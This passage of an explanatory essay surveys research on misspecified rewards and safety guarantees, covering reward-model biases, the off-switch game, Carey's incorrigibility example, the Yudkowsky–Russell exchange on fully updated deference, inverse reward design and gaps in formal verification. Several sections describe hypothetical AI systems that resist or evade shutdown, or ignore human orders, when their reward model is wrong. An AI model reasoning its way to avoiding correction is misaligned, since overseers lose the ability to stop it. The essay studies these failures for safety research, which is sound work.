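In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money.

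Suppose 80% of raters are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the poorer 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But four in five comparisons favor the alternative, and the reward model scores mentioning the grant 1.39 below it. If the poorer raters gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the grant out, yet the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The standard method instead ranks answers by how often each beats the others, a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

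An ensemble would not reveal the problem here, because every member would learn a value close to −1.39. Adding more raters would bring the members closer together.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of values instead of one score. In one version, the distribution for answer $a$ is normal with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ is

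$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This spread represents conflict among the judgements, so it need not shrink as data accumulates.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, with no labels showing the reward model which was which. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions made this error on 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The method also flagged the mixture, since the answers explained 53% of the variation in value in the combined data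 but 89% and 77% in its two halves.

That form of caution suits answers that are helpful by one standard and dangerous by the other. It would not help the low-income students, because the lowest value in the distribution for mentioning the grant is the well-off customers' −1, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out too. Developers can see from the spread that something is missing, but they still have to find out what it is and decide whose preferences should count.

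### Correcting one bias at a time

Once developers identify a bias, such as higher scores for longer answers, they can subtract its effect from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. The confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

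They interpret this as pressure moving from one bias to another. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the answers then sound more confident than they should. The runs do not separate the accuracy lost to this shift from the accuracy lost to brevity itself. The model's tendency to give in to users, another bias, did not change significantly.

The usual tests would miss such a shift because they score a fixed set of answers, whereas training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can reliably reveal it, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the starting language model. In one case, the correction succeeds. In two others, a second bias grows, with a real improvement in one and none in the other. In the fourth, the correction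 overshoots and quality falls.

A published correction for length shows how this can happen. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of the four, the correlation was stronger than before.

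Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell the cases apart by comparing the true quality and every other spurious feature of answers from language models trained with and without the correction. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported all of these measurements. Even a complete report would cover only the features developers had listed, and training could still exploit an unlisted one.

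Sparse autoencoders can add to that list by examining the inside of the reward model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses one to look for features that change a reward model's preference when the meaning of the answers has not changed. For instance, the researchers paraphrased answers, or attached a warning label to the better answer and a reassuring label to the worse one. They then suppressed the features whose average activity rose most. A second version of the method learned a separate adjustment for each answer. Both versions substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy without retraining the reward model.

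The researchers had to think of the changes that exposed the faulty features, though they did not have to name those features in advance. The method also works only on features that the reward model already computes. The autoencoder can find a label that counts for too much, but it cannot find a low-income student's need for a grant if the reward model has no feature for that need.

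## Uncertainty about what people want, and deference to them

The methods in the last section all end with a fixed score for each answer, which then becomes the language model's goal. Some researchers prefer to leave the goal uncertain. Their system keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and uses what people say and do as evidence about which one is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this as a game, now called an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human can observe.

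A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off, but a robot that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to allow being switched off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. A robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value $U$ to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

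Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's shed. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the shed at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Waiting is best because the owner knows whether $U$ is positive or negative and will stop the robot only if it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.

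If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction $e$ of the time, waiting is worth $7 - 13e$, which is better than acting at once unless she is wrong more than 46% of the time. But if the robot were 99% sure that she wanted the shed cleared, it would stop waiting once her error rate passed 2%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

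Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

The robot's uncertainty here is about a single number, so it can cover causes that nobody considered. Suppose the shed contains letters from the owner's mother, and the robot has no concept of sentimental value. It will still wait if it allowed for −20 for some other reason, such as tools the owner might need. The safety factor protected the bridge from rust in the same way.

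### When the true reward is not in the distribution

Now suppose that all the robot's candidate reward functions count only the space the owner would gain and the price her old things would fetch. Clearing the shed is worth 10 under some of them and 2 under the rest, but its true value is −20 because of the letters. Under every candidate, the owner should let the robot go ahead, so it can only interpret her pressing the switch as a mistake. If she ever makes mistakes, the robot's best choice by its own estimate is to clear the shed without asking, whatever odds it gives to 10 and 2.

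*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect. In its example, a safe action is always worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the system uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The system then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the 1 it would get for the safe action or the 0 for shutting down, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

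When the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, people lose 50, an average loss of 2.5. The most they can gain from all other cases is 1.45, so they would be better off without the system.

Carey's faulty formula contains every term it should, but it has a wrong sign. The system treats only $\theta$ as uncertain, and learning $\theta$ cannot correct the sign. The wrong sign therefore causes the same harm as an omission would, just as the six fixed constants did in Varner's model of blood clotting.

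A hard-coded switch, which overrides the system's own choice, does better in this example. People can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives them 0.9 on average. The advantage disappears if the system can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down, but a large reward makes a correct system shut down too. A reward equal to what the system expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for it. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify, and a system with no incentive to remove it even when its reward function is wrong.

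Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, tested the effects of missing and extra features. In each round, a simulated human ordered one of ten actions, sometimes a bad one. The robot estimated how much the human valued each feature from the orders so far, then took the action that ranked highest by that estimate. With the right features, it eventually did better than a robot that always obeyed, because it learned to recognise bad orders. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the right ones, and eventually did just as well. With features missing, it obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

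A robot that serves coffee shows why the two errors differ. Suppose it represents only strength, and the three coffees on offer have strengths of −1, 0 and 1. If its reward is a weight times strength, any nonzero weight makes either the weakest or the strongest coffee the best. The robot therefore always treats an order for the medium coffee as a mistake and never follows it. If the robot also represents price, and the medium coffee is the cheapest, it can explain the order. Extra features let a robot explain more of what people ask for, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many rather than too few.

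They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that fits its weights to one order alone should nearly always choose the ordered action, unless no weights could make that action best. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often its fitted weights would choose the ordered action. If they do so too rarely, the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

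Carey describes an omission that this kind of test would miss. Suppose the system records a better action and a worse one as the same action. The human always orders the better one, and the system predicts every order correctly. Once it starts to act on its own, it takes the worse action every time.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects to the whole approach on these grounds and calls the problem *fully updated deference*. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley works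 on assistance games.

Suppose a robot has three candidate rewards, each equally likely to be right. It can achieve 100 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and people would achieve 60 without it. If it guesses now, it expects 33. If it lets people switch it off, it expects 60. But if it stays on and studies people until it knows which candidate is right before acting, it might expect 95, losing 5 to the delay. So it should avoid being switched off, and should do so from the start if it can foresee all this.

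If the true reward is one of the three, people also get 95 and would lose by switching the robot off. If the true reward is something else, the robot still expects 95, but people may get nothing. In the blog post's example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it has something to learn from people, but only until it asks them.

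Russell replies that such an AI is completely certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its designers gave every other reward a probability of zero. With a broader starting distribution, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He thinks that even if the true reward were missing, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts if the AI had a candidate that gave them 99.9% of the value. He adds that continuing to observe is also an action, and that the AI should let people veto further observation unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

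Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on something far from what they value. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on learning from behaviour. If every choice that is best under the true goal is also best under another goal, then a robot that sees a human make one of those choices still can't be certain which goal is the true one, even if the human is nearly perfect.

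The post's author thinks the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. This is the difference between a wrong parameter value and a missing factor. If the robot's distribution includes the true reward, more evidence favours that reward, and the robot stops deferring once it no longer needs to. If the true reward is missing, the evidence leads the robot to the nearest wrong candidate, as in the fair coin example, and it stops deferring even though this is when people most need it to defer.

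Russell's figure of 99.9% describes what people receive, not how closely the candidate resembles the true reward, so it doesn't settle the matter. In Marklund and colleagues' stepping stone example, one modest error in a reward led to the worst possible result.

### Inverse reward design

A robot can also treat a reward function that its designers wrote as evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers test a reward in some training environment and keep it if it leads to good behaviour there. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights they wrote and $w$ for the weights they really want, the assumption is

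$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designers are at writing rewards.

In their example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever weights the designer writes. The weight on lava has no effect on the formula, so the robot learns nothing about lava from that weight, even if the designer set it to zero.

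The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a short route across lava is worth 10 plus the unknown lava weight, which could be anything from −5 to 5, and a detour is worth 8. A robot that uses the average weight, zero, crosses the lava. One that plans for the worst case values the lava route at 5 and takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason, but they note that such a robot would also avoid good terrain that was new to it, such as a giant pot of gold.

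So far, the robot has had a feature for lava, even though the designer forgot about lava, and only the feature's weight has been unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the feature. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square of the map, whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers fitted to dirt, grass and targets. The robot still mostly avoided lava, because the numbers were different there and many weightings that fitted the three familiar terrains equally well gave lava different rewards.

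The method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then based the reward on the labels. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labeled it as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would also struggle if the robot saw each square only as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose targets are pure yellow (equal parts red and green), grass is pure green and lava is pure red. The reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, so the reward for lava must equal the reward for a target minus the reward for grass. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava is worth 1.2. Every reward function in the set that is right about targets and grass therefore gives lava the highest reward of the three, and worst-case planning over that set sends the robot into the lava.

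If the robot's sensors could not distinguish lava from dirt, no reward function could assign them different rewards, and the robot would have no reason to slow down or ask its designer a question.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) addresses a different error, in which each weight in a reward function might be corrupted independently of the others. When two reward functions disagree, perhaps because one came from what a person said and the other from what she did, the true reward may then take some weights from each. One of the paper's methods, MIRD-IF, therefore keeps probability on behaviour suited to every such mixture.

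In their kitchen example, one source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, while the other gives cake 0 and toast 3. Both give pasta 1. Neither source alone would lead the robot to make pasta, but pasta is what the person wants if both weights of 3 are wrong. Cake and toast both need dough, while pasta needs the flour that the dough would use up. A robot that only compromises between the two sources makes dough, whereas one that allows for every mixture of their weights keeps the flour until it knows more. However, the mixtures contain only weights that at least one source supplied, so if neither source has a weight for the person's nut allergy, no mixture has one either.

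### Mistaken models of how people choose

To infer what people want from what they do, a robot needs a model of how they choose, and this model can have wrong values or missing factors too. The usual model says that people choose an option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}/\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. (This $\beta$ works the opposite way from the one in inverse reward design.)

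A wrong $\beta$ can be harmless. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, tea could be worth 1 more to her than coffee with $\beta = 1$, or 2 more with $\beta = 2$. The robot should bring tea in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong $\beta$ never changes the actions of a robot that uses maximum likelihood. It can change the actions of a robot that also uses its prior beliefs.

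Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far an error in the model of choice can distort the inferred reward. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for how people really choose and $\tilde\pi$ for the model. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

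where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations people meet. With $c = 0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Without this condition, Hong and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small error in the model produces a very large error in the reward. These cases require human behaviour to depart from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. In their experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

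The bound holds whatever the cause of the divergence, so it covers biases that nobody has identified as well as wrong values of $\beta$. But to rely on it, somebody has to know that the divergence is small. If people sometimes do what the model treats as impossible, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no protection. The bound also assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates. It limits only the error in the reward's parameters, and Hong and colleagues note that the resulting harm can be much larger in an unfavourable environment.

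The usual model leaves out whether people noticed all their options, an omission that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. For example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

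Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't solve this. Suppose the robot is considering two reward functions. In one, the flashy pack is worth 2 more than the plain pack, and in the other it is worth 2 less. With $\beta = 1$, one purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the first by $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta = 2$, it multiplies them by only $e$, about 2.7, but after ten purchases the odds have still grown by a factor of about 22,000. If the robot knew that she had seen only one pack, her purchases would not change the odds at all.

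Freedman and colleagues simulated several ways in which the options a robot assumes can differ from those a person really has. The harm varied widely. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. In every class of error the median loss was zero, but the averages differed:

| Options the robot assumes | Best option open to the person? | Average loss |
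|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The losses in the last row are so large because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. In one case, a person had only bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the worse route and included several better ones, so the robot inferred that she was looking for lava.

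Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this worst case less likely. The peanut shopper would still mislead the robot, because the robot's list already contains everything she considered, plus a better pack she never saw. A robot can tell that its list is too short when someone chooses an option not on it, but it can't tell from her purchase that the list is too long.

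## Formal verification and the world outside the proof

A robot that infers what people want can't be certain that it is right. Formal verification offers certainty about a narrower question. Engineers write down a mathematical model $M$ of a system, a property $\varphi$ that the system should have and the assumptions $A$ they make about its surroundings. They then prove

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; (M \models \varphi),$$

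which means that if the assumptions hold, the model satisfies the property. A computer can check every step, so mistakes in the reasoning are rare. But the proof doesn't show that the assumptions are true, that the real system behaves like the model, or that the property covers everything people mean by "safe".

### A braking controller

Suppose engineers design automatic brakes for a car. A car travelling at speed $v$ on a road with friction $\mu$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. The engineers don't know how slippery the road will be, so they assume only that $\mu$ is at least 0.4, and have the car brake as soon as an obstacle is within

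$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.4 \times g}.$$

In one example, engineers prove that a car stops in time at every speed and for every friction value of 0.4 or higher. If the road is icy, with a friction of 0.1, the assumption is false and the car may crash. This is a misestimated parameter, and the engineers can extend the range and prove the result again, but the car will then brake much earlier.

Now suppose the sensor takes 0.3 seconds to report an obstacle. The model has no variable for this delay, during which the car travels a further $0.3v$.

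| Speed | Car should brake at | Needs on a dry road ($\mu = 0.7$) | Needs at $\mu = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 51.0 m | 35.2 m | 57.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 3.2 m | 3.3 m | 4.7 m |

At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the margin for friction covers the distance lost to the delay. From the same speed on the slippery road, the car hits the obstacle at about 25 kilometres an hour. At 5 metres per second it hits the obstacle even on the dry road, because the margin shrinks with the square of the speed, while the distance lost to the delay shrinks only in proportion to the speed. Tests on a dry road at high speed would therefore not expose the fault.

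Once somebody thinks of the delay, the engineers can add $v\tau$ to the braking distance, where $\tau$ is the longest delay they allow for, and prove the new design safe. But the property still covers only the obstacle in front, so a car can satisfy it while braking so hard that the driver behind runs into it.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in three real software systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a *protocol*, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent. The developers of all three had written computer-checked proofs. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

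| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and operating system | 11 | A duplicated message makes a server repeat an old update |
| Specification | 2 | The property does not require servers to ignore repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success although the prover has crashed |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about what lay outside the proof. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. After one duplicated message, a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

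Verdi had errors of both kinds in the same operation. A server that has been offline asks the others for the updates it missed. If it had missed about 200 requests, the reply was too large for the space the programmers had set aside, and the server crashed. They fixed this by enlarging the space. If the offline server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the server preparing the reply ran out of one type of working memory and crashed. The code that failed came from the proved part of the system, but the proof did not account for memory, so it contained no memory limit to correct.

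The omission in IronFleet's specification is easier to miss. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code ignored the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this safeguard, and the software still passed verification. If a bank used the altered version, it might credit a deposit twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover repeated requests, and that the application could deal with them. But other people who relied on the proof could be unaware of the omission.

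Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for requirements missing from a specification. It disables pieces of code at random and runs the verification again. If the software still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. The tool can find a missing requirement only if the programmers implemented it anyway.

The proofs still seem to have protected the part they covered. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs, although the totals are not comparable because those systems are much larger and have many more users.

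### A gap between two correct proofs

Wi-Fi networks long relied on a security standard called WPA2. A device and a router first exchange messages to agree on a secret key, a step called the handshake, and then use the key to encrypt what they send. In 2005 He and colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as certain numbers used with the key never repeat.

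*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could undermine Wi-Fi encryption by making a device reinstall a key it was already using. The cryptographer Matthew Green judged in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the 2005 proof about the handshake still seemed correct. That proof did not model when a device installs the key. The proofs about encryption assumed that the numbers used with the key would not repeat, but whether they repeat depends on when the device installs it.

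Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger later built the first model detailed enough to reveal the attacks, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). The model allows the numbers to repeat and lets an attacker exploit the repeats. The attacks appear in the model when it leaves out the countermeasures, and Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret once certain countermeasures are included. They could add the missing step because Vanhoef and Piessens had already found it.

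### The arithmetic of neural networks

Changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice can often make a neural network misclassify it. For a given image, a verifier tries to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers use *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In a common format, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001 and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6.

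Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these tiny differences to make verified networks fail. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that the network's answer was stable. Then they found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer and added minute random changes, looking for one that would let rounding errors alter it. They tried this on 64 images with each of five ways of running the network's calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted change that altered the answer, although the verifier had proved that none existed.

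An ordinary photograph is unlikely to lie so close to the boundary between two answers, so this is mainly a danger when somebody is looking for failures. Jia and Rinard reject the use of a safety margin, such as proving stability for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. They argue that nobody has proved that the rounding error stays within the margin, and that someone who supplies the network can design it to make the error matter more.

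Jia and Rinard also tested a second verifier, CROWN, which uses conservative approximations. It did not certify any of the 32 dimmed images of handwritten digits, so these approximations gave some protection against rounding, which CROWN did not model. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the image, they could make CROWN give a false certification too.

They recommend calculating limits on the rounding error and including them in the proof, or restricting the network to coarse steps so that rounding removes the error completely. The first remedy resembles a robust control engineer's bound on all the errors in her model. This remedy works only for the calculation methods the limits cover, so a faster method or a new chip may need a new analysis.

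### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending verification from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

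Under their definition, the world model should include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. This means that no relevant phenomenon should be missing. It is harder to know whether a model meets this requirement than to state it.

Part of Dalrymple and colleagues' answer is to build uncertainty into the model. If several models are plausible, the verifier can use a probability distribution over them. If nobody can assign probabilities (*Knightian* uncertainty), the model can give a set of possibilities, and the proof must hold for all of them. They suggest treating human behaviour this second way instead of trying to predict it. A model for a self-driving car might allow anything on the road to move in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. It would cover a Onewheel below that speed, even if the engineers had never seen one.

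They also give a simple calculation for the chance that the model itself is wrong. If that chance is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a system proved safe within the model should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Over 1,000 steps, an $\epsilon$ of one in a million gives 99.9%, and an $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand gives 37%. Somebody has to supply $\epsilon$. Engineers can estimate it from the model's past errors if those are a good guide to its future ones, but past errors may reveal little about a factor that has not yet mattered.

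Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that, in the near term, formal guarantees will not cover the most serious threats from AI. In his example, engineers verified that the landing software for NASA's Perseverance rover would not fail because of internal bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

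He also considers a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. He argues that knowing whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with such a proof, a buyer would need to inspect the machine to know that it was the one the proof described.

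A reader objected under the post that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The correction is fair, and the narrower proof doesn't require simulating bodies. But somebody has to list the pathogens, and the proof gives no protection against one that is not on the list. The narrower goal simplifies the world model by leaving more out of the specification.

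Dickson also describes the proposal as promising failure rates of zero, although its definition allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. This weakens his complaint that engineers can offer only estimates. But missing factors are still a problem, because a probability calculated from a model, like a proof, depends on what the model contains.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general worry about complexity by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer who reads the braking proof can see that it has no term for delay, which they could not learn from a record of successful test drives alone. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs.

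Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied under Dickson's post that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. Another reader answered that this works for a program's own behaviour, but that to prove the program will not harm something elsewhere, one would first have to describe every way the rest of the world could be harmed. For example, a program might send an ordinary sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

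In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. One of his results is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro's reply partly answers this argument, because engineers can design systems to avoid the hard cases, but it does not help them notice what a specification lacks.

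### When the true theory is missing

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a system that learns its world model and blocks actions that seem too dangerous. It keeps a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data $D$ arrive. For a proposed action $x$, it then picks the theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

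$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, and another has a probability of 10% and implies a 20% chance. The weighted average chance of harm is 2.1%. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.0009 and 0.02, so the system picks the second theory and treats the chance of harm as 20%. If its limit were 5%, it would block the action even though the average is below the limit.

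Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under $\tilde\tau$. The proof assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. The data then eventually make the true theory the most probable, so any theory that scores higher in the formula must predict at least as high a chance of harm.

They also prove a bound for data that are not independent, which is the more realistic case. The system ranks its theories by probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and the theories above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives. This limit holds at all times with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, provided that

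$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory. For 95% confidence and a prior of one in a thousand, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. If the true theory is missing, its prior is zero, and no positive $\alpha$ is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues note that when no theory on the list is true, belief moves to those nearest the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as it did for the fair coin. The braking example shows how this can defeat the protection. Suppose every theory the system considers has a different value of friction and no delay, and its data are stops from 20 metres per second on the dry road. The car takes 35.2 metres to stop, so the system converges on a friction of about 0.58, which explains that distance without a delay. It then calculates that a car at 5 metres per second can stop in 2.2 metres. It would let the car wait to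 brake until an obstacle was 3 metres away, and the car, which needs 3.3 metres to stop, would hit it.

Their experiment did not test this kind of failure. A simulated agent chose among ten actions whose rewards followed one of 1,024 possible rules, and it "exploded" if a reward was too high. The system's list of candidate rules always included the true one. With a small $\alpha$, the system blocked almost every action, and with a large one, it often underestimated the danger of risky actions.

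Bengio and colleagues list the requirement among their open problems. They suggest that bounds based on partial explanations, such as the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might avoid the need for a single theory that describes everything correctly.

### When proofs become cheap

Proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI systems can now write very large ones quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days using the proof-checking language Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

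Lean checks the proof's 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them to trust it. But Lean checks only that they prove the stated theorem, and a mistake in the statement would make the proof worthless. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The statement takes one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, said that the proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". A proof about a car or a chatbot needs many more assumptions, and no standard library contains the correct definition of "safe".

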